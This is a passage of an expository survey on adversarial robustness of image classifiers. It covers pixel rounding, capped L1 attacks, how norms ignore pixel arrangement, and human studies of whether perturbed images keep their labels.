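Rounding can also erase a perturbation with a substantial L2 length. Moving every value of an ImageNet image by 0.4 of a level gives an L2 length of 0.61, nearly a third of the usual budget of 2, but the saved image is identical to the original. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) compared attacks with and without the whole-level requirement. The requirement made almost no difference to attacks with large distortions. But attacks that search for the smallest successful change stop just past the class boundary,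 and rounding sometimes pushed their images back into the correct class.

Attackers can recover much of this loss. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the Carlini–Wagner attack, rounds the finished image and, if that spoils the attack, searches nearby images with integer pixel values, changing one value at a time. This search never failed in the paper's experiments. *DMS* (2024) uses the gradient to decide whether to round each value up or down, so that rounding helps raise the classifier's error. Results for real-valued attacks are thus a reasonable guide to what an attacker can do with image files, except at very small budgets.

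Some defences deliberately make pixel levels much coarser. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) compared a classifier's answers before and after simplifying the image, for instance by using fewer shades, and treated a large difference as a sign of attack. In tests where the attackers didn't know about the defence, a combination of such checks caught 98 percent of attacks on MNIST and 85 percent on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with about 5 percent false alarms.

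Small changes can remain after coarse rounding. With 20 evenly spaced shades, neighbouring shades are 13.4 brightness levels apart, so a shift of eight levels moves about 60 percent of values to the next shade and leaves the rest unchanged. The average change is still eight levels. *Dithering Defense* (2026) rounds each pixel to a few shades and passes the rounding error on to its neighbours. In its examples, the attack remained almost unchanged with 20 shades, but with three shades the classifier labelled all six attacked images correctly.

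### Capping each change in an L1 attack

L1 attacks usually make large changes to a few values, while L-infinity attacks make small changes to nearly all of them. To test whether L1 attacks need their large changes, Shirian and colleagues capped the change to each value. The exact projection needs only one adjustment, which is to lower the room $\gamma_i$ to the cap wherever the cap is smaller.

With an L1 budget of 4, an attacker can change eight pixel values by half their range each. If no value can change by more than 16/255, the attacker must change at least 64 values to use the whole budget. This cap weakens the attack only slightly if the 64th most useful value is nearly as useful as the first.

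This seems to be common in ordinarily trained networks. Shirian and colleagues tested three attacks on six such networks and, for each of the 18 combinations, chose the tightest cap that kept at least 95 percent of the attack's success. These caps were all 32/255 or tighter. Under them, the attacks kept a median of 97 percent of their success, and the number of values responsible for most of the attack's effect typically almost tripled.

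The cap reduced the largest change even when the total change was the same. For an ImageNet ResNet-50, the researchers reran the uncapped attack on each image with the same L1 size that the capped attack had used. The largest change was typically 117 brightness levels without the cap and 4 with it.

The attack has to apply the cap while it searches. On one CIFAR-10 network, L1-APGD succeeded on 92.2 percent of images when it searched under a cap of 16/255, but on 46.7 percent when the researchers clipped its finished perturbations to the same cap. For FMN, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, the figures were 91.9 and 3.8 percent. Clipping removes part of the perturbation after the search has ended, so the attack can't use the freed budget elsewhere.

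The 97 percent figure compares each attack with its own uncapped run, which may be a weak search. On an ImageNet vision transformer, L1-APGD succeeded on 63.5 percent of images without a cap and 78.8 percent with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search must have missed many successful ones. The selected cap of 4/255 gave 67.3 percent, or 106 percent of the uncapped result but 85 percent of the best result. The budgets were also small, at 4 for the CIFAR datasets and 20 for ImageNet, compared with the usual 12 and 255.

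Adversarially trained networks gave more mixed results. The table shows the tightest cap that kept 95 percent of each attack's success:

| Network trained against | L1-APGD | SLIDE |
|---|---|---|
| L1, CIFAR-10 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
| All three norms, CIFAR-10 | 64/255 | 64/255 |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | No cap tested | 64/255 |
| L-infinity, ImageNet | No cap tested | 4/255 |

Every cap, even 64/255, cut L1-APGD's success against networks trained on the cube by more than 5 percent. A cap of 8/255 would keep all the allowed changes inside the usual CIFAR-10 cube, and these networks were trained to resist such changes. The 4/255 in the last row means little, because even without a cap SLIDE fooled that network on only 6 percent of images, while L1-APGD fooled it on 21 percent.

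The contrast between sparse L1 attacks and dense L-infinity attacks is therefore partly a product of how the attacks search. In eight of the 18 settings with ordinary networks, the selected cap was no larger than the usual L-infinity budget for that dataset, so the capped perturbations were inside both the L1 ball and the usual cube. Croce and Hein had found no L1 adversarial examples inside the cube in their 2019 tests, but nothing in those attacks kept the perturbations there. The contrast is real for networks trained on the cube, because their remaining weakness is to large changes in a few values. This is why a cube score is a poor guide to L1 robustness.

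### The order of the pixels

Pixel limits and rounding change the shapes, but the norms themselves don't depend on how the pixels are arranged. Shuffling the pixels of the original and the altered image in the same way makes both unrecognisable but leaves all three norms of their difference unchanged.

A grey image of four by four pixels shows what this hides. Its left half has the value 0.2 and its right half 0.8, so it contains one vertical edge. A simple linear edge detector adds up the right half and subtracts the left, which gives a score of 4.8. The table compares four changes:

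| Change | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | Edge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel 0.1 brighter | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4.8 |
| Checkerboard noise, each pixel 0.1 up or down | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4.8 |
| Left half 0.1 brighter, right half 0.1 darker | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| Picture moved one pixel to the right | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

The first three changes are the same size in every norm. The first makes the picture lighter, the second adds a texture and the third lowers the contrast. Only the third affects the edge detector, and it is the most damaging change that a cube of radius 0.1 allows. Sen and colleagues found with the panda photograph that people don't see such changes as equal either.

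Shifting the picture by one pixel leaves its content almost unchanged, but the L-infinity size of this change is six times that of the other changes. The size depends on the picture, since shifting a blank wall changes nothing, while shifting fine stripes can change every pixel. A cube of radius 8/255 contains a one-pixel shift only if neighbouring pixels along the direction of the shift differ by at most eight levels. For the edge in this example, the cube contains shifts of up to about a twentieth of a pixel.

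Engineers who work on image compression and restoration met the same problem long before adversarial examples. They often measured quality by the mean squared error, which is the squared L2 norm divided by the number of values. This gives the first three rows of the table the same score. *Mean Squared Error* (Wang and Bovik, 2009) describes it as a poor measure of what people see, and reports growing interest in alternatives for that reason.

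The similarity of neighbouring pixels also affects how budgets should change with resolution. Suppose each pixel of the four-by-four picture becomes a block of four identical pixels. The picture looks the same, but the edge score rises from 4.8 to 19.2. The next table gives the share of the score that an attacker can remove with the same budgets as before:

| Budget | 4 × 4 pixels | 8 × 8 pixels |
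|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 0.1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| L2 0.4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| L1 1.6 | 1/3 | 1/12 |

Tanay and Griffin argued that adding pixels doesn't by itself make an image easier to attack under an L-infinity limit if the extra pixels only repeat what their neighbours show. They were answering a popular explanation of adversarial examples from Goodfellow and colleagues, who had argued that many tiny changes add up to a large change in a linear classifier's score when an image has many pixels. Tanay and Griffin replied that the score itself also grows with the number of pixels, so the ratio of the change to the score stays the same.

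In this example, an L2 budget must grow with the square root of the number of pixels to stay equally strong, and an L1 budget must grow in proportion to that number. The usual budgets roughly follow this rule. If we scale the CIFAR-10 budgets up to ImageNet's size, then halve them because the L-infinity budget is also halved, we get 1.75 for L2 and 294 for L1, compared with the usual 2 and 255.

### Norms between L1 and L2

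Researchers nearly always choose L1, L2 or L-infinity, but any exponent $p$ of at least 1 gives a norm. For $p$ between 1 and 2, the ball in the plane is a diamond with bulging sides and rounded corners. Ignoring pixel limits, the best perturbation against a linear classifier changes each value in proportion to its weight raised to the power $1/(p-1)$. A value with twice the weight of another moves twice as far at $p=2$, four times as far at $p=1.5$ and about ten times as far at $p=1.3$.

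*Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Eilers, Duhme and Jiang, 2026) looks for the exponent p that best combines sparsity and smoothness, two properties often thought to make perturbations harder to see. A sparse perturbation concentrates its change in a few pixels. A smooth one varies little between neighbouring pixels, so blurring hardly changes it. Rearranging the pixels of a perturbation can change its smoothness but not its ℓp norm.

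They tested nine network architectures on four datasets, with values of $p$ from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05. For each combination they chose the budget that cut accuracy to a third of its normal level, so that all attacks did equal damage. They then scaled two measures of sparsity and three of smoothness from 0 to 1, and picked the value of $p$ that maximized the lowest of the five scores.

The best balance between sparsity and smoothness was usually at a $p$ between 1.3 and 1.5. The best values clustered around 1.3 for convolutional networks, but varied more for transformers and were often between 1.4 and 1.5. As $p$ increased, smoothness stopped improving at about 1.4, and sparsity fell most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8. After adversarial training, attacks with $p$ near 1 had to change a larger share of the pixels, and for some transformers they had to change almost the whole image.

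The perturbations depended on the attack algorithm as well as on the exponent $p$. Eilers and colleagues used L1-APGD at $p=1$ and another method, which also keeps pixel values within the valid range, for every larger $p$. For most networks, the second method at $p=1.01$ changed fewer pixels than L1-APGD did at $p=1$, although the two balls are almost identical. This jump is the main reason that measured sparsity peaked near $p=1.3$ instead of at $p=1$.

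The range from 1.3 to 1.5 is a compromise between numerical measures that are assumed to count equally. Eilers and colleagues did not test L-infinity attacks or ask people to look at the images, so their results can't show whether a norm in this range would be a better test than the cube or would produce perturbations that are harder to see.

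## Whether people see the same thing throughout the cube

Evaluators assign each photograph's label to every image in the cube around it. Their robustness scores are valid only if people would give all those images the same label.

People can notice that an image has been changed and still see the same object in it. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people usually recognised perturbed images as perturbed once the budget reached 4/255, and their success rate passed 80 percent at 8/255. Perturbations at the usual budgets are therefore often visible, but a faintly speckled picture of a frog still shows a frog. To test whether the original label still applies to a perturbed image, researchers have to ask people what the image shows.

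### Same distance, different answers

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, put that question to 399 people online. Each person saw 25 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10 and chose one of ten labels for each. One group saw unaltered images. Another saw images altered to fool a robust network from Mądry and colleagues, with no attempt to mislead people. The remaining group saw images altered by about the same amount but designed to mislead both people and the network. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

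| Images and size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 to 5 percent of pixels | 95 | 97 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 length of 6 | 93 | 89 | 57 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity of 0.1 | 91 | 79 | 36 |

The MNIST experiment limited the number of changed pixels (L0), and no experiment used L1. A member of the team redrew 75 digits in a photo editor, changing about 35 of the 784 pixels in each. For CIFAR-10, a program altered the images, keeping their structural similarity to the originals high in one group and low in the other.

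People were almost as confident about the redrawn digits as about the unaltered ones, so they probably saw clear digits of another class. On the misleading L-infinity images, average confidence fell from 4.45 to 3.04 on a five-point scale, so many of those images were probably just hard to make out.

The CIFAR-10 budgets were also far larger than usual. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 is about 25 brightness levels, three times the standard 8, and an L2 budget of 6 is twelve times the standard 0.5. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that fooling people might be impossible with smaller budgets. An L2 ball of radius 6 contains the whole cube of radius 0.1, so a perfect attacker could mislead at least as many people with it. The L2 images misled fewer people only because the program didn't find the most misleading ones, so the results don't show that L2 is the safer norm.

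### Digits that change class within the budget

An ordinary adversarial example changes the classifier's prediction while people still see the same class. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues studied the reverse, which they called invariance-based adversarial examples, in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019). In these, people see a new class but the classifier's prediction stays the same.

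A simple case is a classifier that first rounds every pixel to black (0) or white (1). If an image of a digit is purely black and white, no change smaller than 0.5 per pixel affects the rounded image, so the classifier withstands every attack within a budget of 0.4. But an attacker with that budget can fade old strokes from 1 to 0.6 and draw new ones at 0.4 on the black background. People may now see a 4 where there was a 1, but the rounded image is unchanged, so the classifier still outputs 1.

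Jacobsen and colleagues built images to test real networks without using any network's outputs. For a given test digit, they slightly rotated, shifted, slanted and resized training digits from another class, and picked the version closest to the test digit. Then they moved each pixel of the test digit towards that version by at most 0.3.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, extended the experiment to a budget of 0.4. One of them also altered 50 test digits by hand, using an editor that enforced the limit. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. All of them agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered ones, but many altered digits got a new label:

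| Budget | Made by program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The 21 percent includes every digit for which the most common answer changed. When Jacobsen and colleagues required at least 70 percent of viewers to agree on the new label, the figure was 14 percent.

The sharp rise for handmade digits makes sense given how much contrast each budget leaves. At a budget of 0.3, an old stroke can fade only to 0.7 and a new one can reach only 0.3, so the old stroke stays much brighter. At 0.4, the values are 0.6 and 0.4, which are close enough for a careful editor to change which digit people see.

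Tramèr and colleagues then ran several networks on the digits that people had relabelled. ABS is a classifier that models what each digit looks like, and Binary-ABS is a version that uses only black and white. The table compares each network's usual robust accuracy, scored with the original labels, with how often it gave the new label that people chose:

| Network | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Agreed with people at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 | Agreed with people at 0.4 |
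|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| Trained on the cube of 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |

At both budgets, the undefended network agreed with people most often, and the network with the highest robust accuracy agreed least often. The samples are small, since the program's images produced only 21 relabelled digits at 0.3 and 37 at 0.4. In the 2019 experiment, an undefended network agreed with people on none of the relabelled digits at 0.3, so the result at 0.4 is the stronger evidence.

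### When a proof guarantees the wrong answer

If the cube around an image contains a picture of another class, a robust classifier must give that picture the original label too. This error follows from the definition of robustness, so a better proof or a stronger attack can't remove it.

Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this on a certified network, which provably gives the original label to at least 87 percent of MNIST test digits under every change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 images at that budget, the network gave the original label 96 percent of the time but agreed with people on only 63 percent. On the 50 handmade images, it agreed with people on 12 percent, close to the 10 percent expected from random guessing.

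If people would relabel 88 percent of test digits somewhere within the budget, and the network provably keeps its answer on 87 percent, then at least 75 percent of the digits must belong to both groups. For each of those digits, the cube would contain an image that the network is certain to get wrong, so its robust accuracy by human labels could be no higher than 25 percent. This estimate is rough because fifty digits are a small sample, but even a large sampling error would leave the true robust accuracy far below 87 percent.

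Networks can learn such excessive robustness because training on MNIST doesn't penalise it. The digits are centred, upright and nearly black and white, and no two digits of different classes are within 0.4 of each other, so the data contains no examples of a faint new stroke changing a digit's class.

Tramèr and colleagues built a small example in which this can be calculated exactly. One feature, $x_1$, is $1/2$ for one class and $-1/2$ for the other, and its sign defines the true label. Another feature, $x_2$, is 1 or −1 and has the same sign as $x_1$ in, say, 99 percent of the collected data. A classifier that uses only the sign of $x_2$ is 99 percent accurate, and because no change below 1 can flip that sign, its robust accuracy at a budget of 0.99 is also 99 percent. But an attacker can change the true class by moving $x_1$ across zero, which takes a change of slightly more than 0.5,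 and the classifier will still give the same answer.

Something similar may happen with real digits. The number of bright pixels is a poor guide to whether people would call a drawing an 8, but within MNIST it is a fairly good clue, and small changes barely affect it. Tramèr and colleagues tried to weaken such clues by rotating and shifting the digits during training. The resulting networks' labels matched people's more often, although networks trained at large budgets still did worse on this measure than an undefended network.

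Training at a smaller budget only partly avoids the problem. Networks trained at larger budgets agreed with people less often on the relabelled digits. But a network trained at 0.2, which had only 6 percent robust accuracy at 0.3, still showed unwanted invariance beyond its training budget. It was more likely than an undefended network to keep the old label on digits altered by 0.3 or more.

Tramèr and colleagues also proved that replacing the norm with another distance isn't an easy solution. If a distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, anyone could classify perfectly by storing one example of each class and choosing the nearest. Finding such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification problem itself. This applies to LPIPS as much as to L-infinity.

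A robustness test, however, only needs a budget small enough that no image of another class lies within it. MNIST budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 are too large for many digits, but they are about ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255.

### The human ceiling on CIFAR-10

The clearest evidence at 8/255 comes from a study of how far more computing power could raise robust accuracy. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images. They fitted the results with formulas such as

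$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ remains however large they become. With artificial images as good as real ones, the formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90 percent.

To find out why, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network (73.71 percent robust accuracy), first in the attacked versions and then in the originals. GPT-4, a language model that can process images, labelled the attacked versions too. The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid.

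In 39 percent of the invalid images, most of the people and the network made the same mistake. These pictures seemed to show a clear object of the wrong class. Others showed no clear object. Bartoldson and colleagues calculated accuracy with and without the invalid images:

| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid ones |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People, estimated | 90.46% | 96.46% |

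The estimate for people assumes that they would correctly label all 7,371 images on which the network withstood the attack. It also relies on attacks aimed at the network, and an attacker who searched the same cubes for images that mislead people would presumably find more. For both reasons, people's true accuracy under attack is probably below 90 percent.

But the attack didn't cause every human error. People labelled about 64 percent of the 2,629 attacked images correctly, and Bartoldson and colleagues describe this as 25 percent lower than for the originals. If they mean percentage points, people mislabelled about 11 percent of the originals. Roughly 3 of the 9.5 points that people lose would then come from pictures that are hard to recognise at 32 by 32 pixels even before an attack.

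The match between the human estimate and the predicted limit of 90 percent suggests a ceiling near that figure, but three labellers from one team and an extrapolated curve are weak evidence for an exact value. There is stronger evidence that some cubes of radius 8/255 contain images that people put in another class. A network that scored 100 percent on the usual benchmark would have to get those images wrong.

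Invalid images account for only part of the networks' errors. The best network failed on 26.3 percent of the test set, and the invalid images make up 7.3 percent. The current leader, at 75.28 percent accuracy, is well below the estimate for people, so the benchmark can still measure real progress. Bartoldson and colleagues calculated that reaching human accuracy with 2024 methods would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, compared with about $10^{21}$ for their best network.

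Nobody looked for invalid images in the cubes around the 7,371 photographs on which the network withstood AutoAttack. Some of those cubes may also contain pictures of another class. If the network still assigns those pictures the class of the original photograph, as its score suggests, it is making the same kind of mistake as the MNIST networks, but the benchmark counts it as a success.

### Which attacks mislead people

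Random noise of eight brightness levels rarely looks like anything, so whether an attack changes what people see depends heavily on the network used to create it. Bartoldson and colleagues cite experiments by Gaziv and colleagues (2023) in which small L2 changes to ImageNet photographs misled people more easily when the attacked network was robust. In earlier experiments, changes made with ordinary networks misled people only when they had limited time to look. To fool a robust network, an attack apparently has to alter features that people also use.

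A dispute over a defence called a multi-resolution self-ensemble produced further examples at 8/255. An earlier attack had reduced the defence's accuracy to nearly zero, but it had changed the images by much more than the stated limit of 8/255. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports an accuracy above 20 percent on CIFAR-100 once the attack stayed within that limit. In two of the images that still fooled the network, a house had become a road and the sea had become a mountain. Members of a lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, gave these images the same wrong labels as the network.

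A short list of answer options can exaggerate agreement between people and networks. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that this agreement was weak on adversarial images and varied widely between participants and images. Much of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. Agreement fell to near chance when the experiments controlled for the choice of images and answer options. The experiments weren't limited to small L-infinity changes, so they don't refute the lecture result, but they are a good reason to give it little weight. Bartoldson and colleagues' finding is less vulnerable to this problem because their labellers chose from all ten classes and also labelled the originals.

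Perturbations can also affect what people perceive without making them see another object. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that subtle changes designed to mislead networks also influence people. Someone might think an altered picture of an elephant looks slightly more like a clock than the original does, and still call it an elephant. This influence shows that people and networks share some sensitivities, but it doesn't make the copied label wrong.

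### How many images a network accepts as a dog

The cube contains only images close to each photograph. Researchers have also asked whether training a network to be robust inside the cube makes it more like human vision outside it. Salvatore and colleagues studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with a probability above 0.9. They started with images of random noise and adjusted each one until it was in the set for a class such as "dog".

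They then measured in how many directions the resulting images varied. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th of a set of perpendicular directions, chosen so that variation along each is uncorrelated with the others, their main measure is the participation ratio,

$$\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

The dimension equals $k$ if the images vary equally in $k$ directions and not at all in the others. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. It fell as robust accuracy rose across the 18 networks studied, reaching about 250 for the most robust. The gap was even larger for an ordinary ImageNet network, which had more than 130,000 dimensions compared with about 20 for photographs.

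Most of the images that the networks classified with high confidence still looked like noise to the researchers. The exceptions came from the most robust networks, in the classes with the lowest dimensions. One network with a robust accuracy of 71 percent produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, with dimensions between 80 and 140 for those classes. This is some evidence that robustness on the cube makes the images a network assigns to a class more like those a person would assign to it.

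The dimension is weaker evidence of how many images are accepted than it seems. Although Salvatore and colleagues argue that volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, a set can vary in every direction and have no volume. The 6,144 corners of the L1 ball, for instance, have a participation ratio of 3,072. The starting point also affects the dimension. Random noise varies in every direction, and a small change is enough to make an ordinary network confident, so the finished images keep most of that variation.

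The comparison with people is also difficult because the figure of 10 describes photographs in CIFAR-10, not every picture that a person would call a dog. People still see a dog when faint noise is added to its photograph, and the noise can vary in all 3,072 directions. The threshold of 0.9 is also stricter for robust networks, which typically give probabilities of only 60 to 70 percent to test images they classify correctly, so part of the drop in dimension may come from measuring a more extreme set of images.

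Nearly all of this takes place far outside the cube. For the classes with the lowest dimensions, the accepted image was typically at an L2 distance of about 24 from the starting noise, while a corner of the usual CIFAR-10 cube is 1.74 from the photograph. For one class, trucks, Salvatore and colleagues also started from photographs, and the distances were slightly shorter but closely tracked those from noise. The results can help explain why some networks are easier to attack than others, but they can't show whether a particular cube contains pictures of another class.

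### Images that divide robust networks

A more direct comparison with people used images on which robust networks disagree. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik and colleagues took four ImageNet networks trained on the cube of radius 4/255. For each pair of networks, they searched for images that the two confidently put in different classes, such as lion and race car. They searched the outputs of an image generator, so the images contained object-like forms instead of noise.

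The search produced 1,008 images. Sixty people each judged 168 of them, choosing between the two classes that the networks had picked. The networks agreed with an individual person's choice 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the time, while the majority of the image's other viewers agreed with it 85.0 to 86.8 percent of the time. Agreement with the networks stayed near 50 percent even on images that all ten of their viewers labelled the same way.

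On every image the two networks gave opposite answers, so each person's choice had to agree with exactly one of them, and the networks' average had to be about 50 percent. One network could still have been consistently closer to people than its rivals. In simulations, a network that matched people's judgments scored 85.5 to 87.9 percent, and none of the four came near that.

This constraint does not apply to the 17 other robust networks from RobustBench that Reznik and colleagues tested, because those networks played no part in making the images. On average, they agreed with individual participants 67.3 percent of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time. The networks therefore did better than chance but matched people clearly less often than people matched one another, at least on images chosen because robust networks disagree about them. Agreement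 on ordinary photographs would presumably be much higher.

None of this contradicts the networks' scores on the cube. The generator made the pictures from scratch, so they aren't small alterations of photographs, and the researchers say the disagreements aren't failures of robustness within the training budget. Training on the cube directly guides a network's answers only close to photographs.

Robust networks seem closer to people than ordinary ones. Reznik and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) that used images on which a robust and an ordinary MNIST or CIFAR-10 network disagreed. People tended to agree with the robust network. But among the 17 robust ImageNet networks, accuracy under attack was not significantly associated with agreement with people. The two findings are compatible if most of the improvement comes between no robustness and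 moderate robustness, and later gains on the benchmark add little. Seventeen networks are also too few to rule out a modest association.
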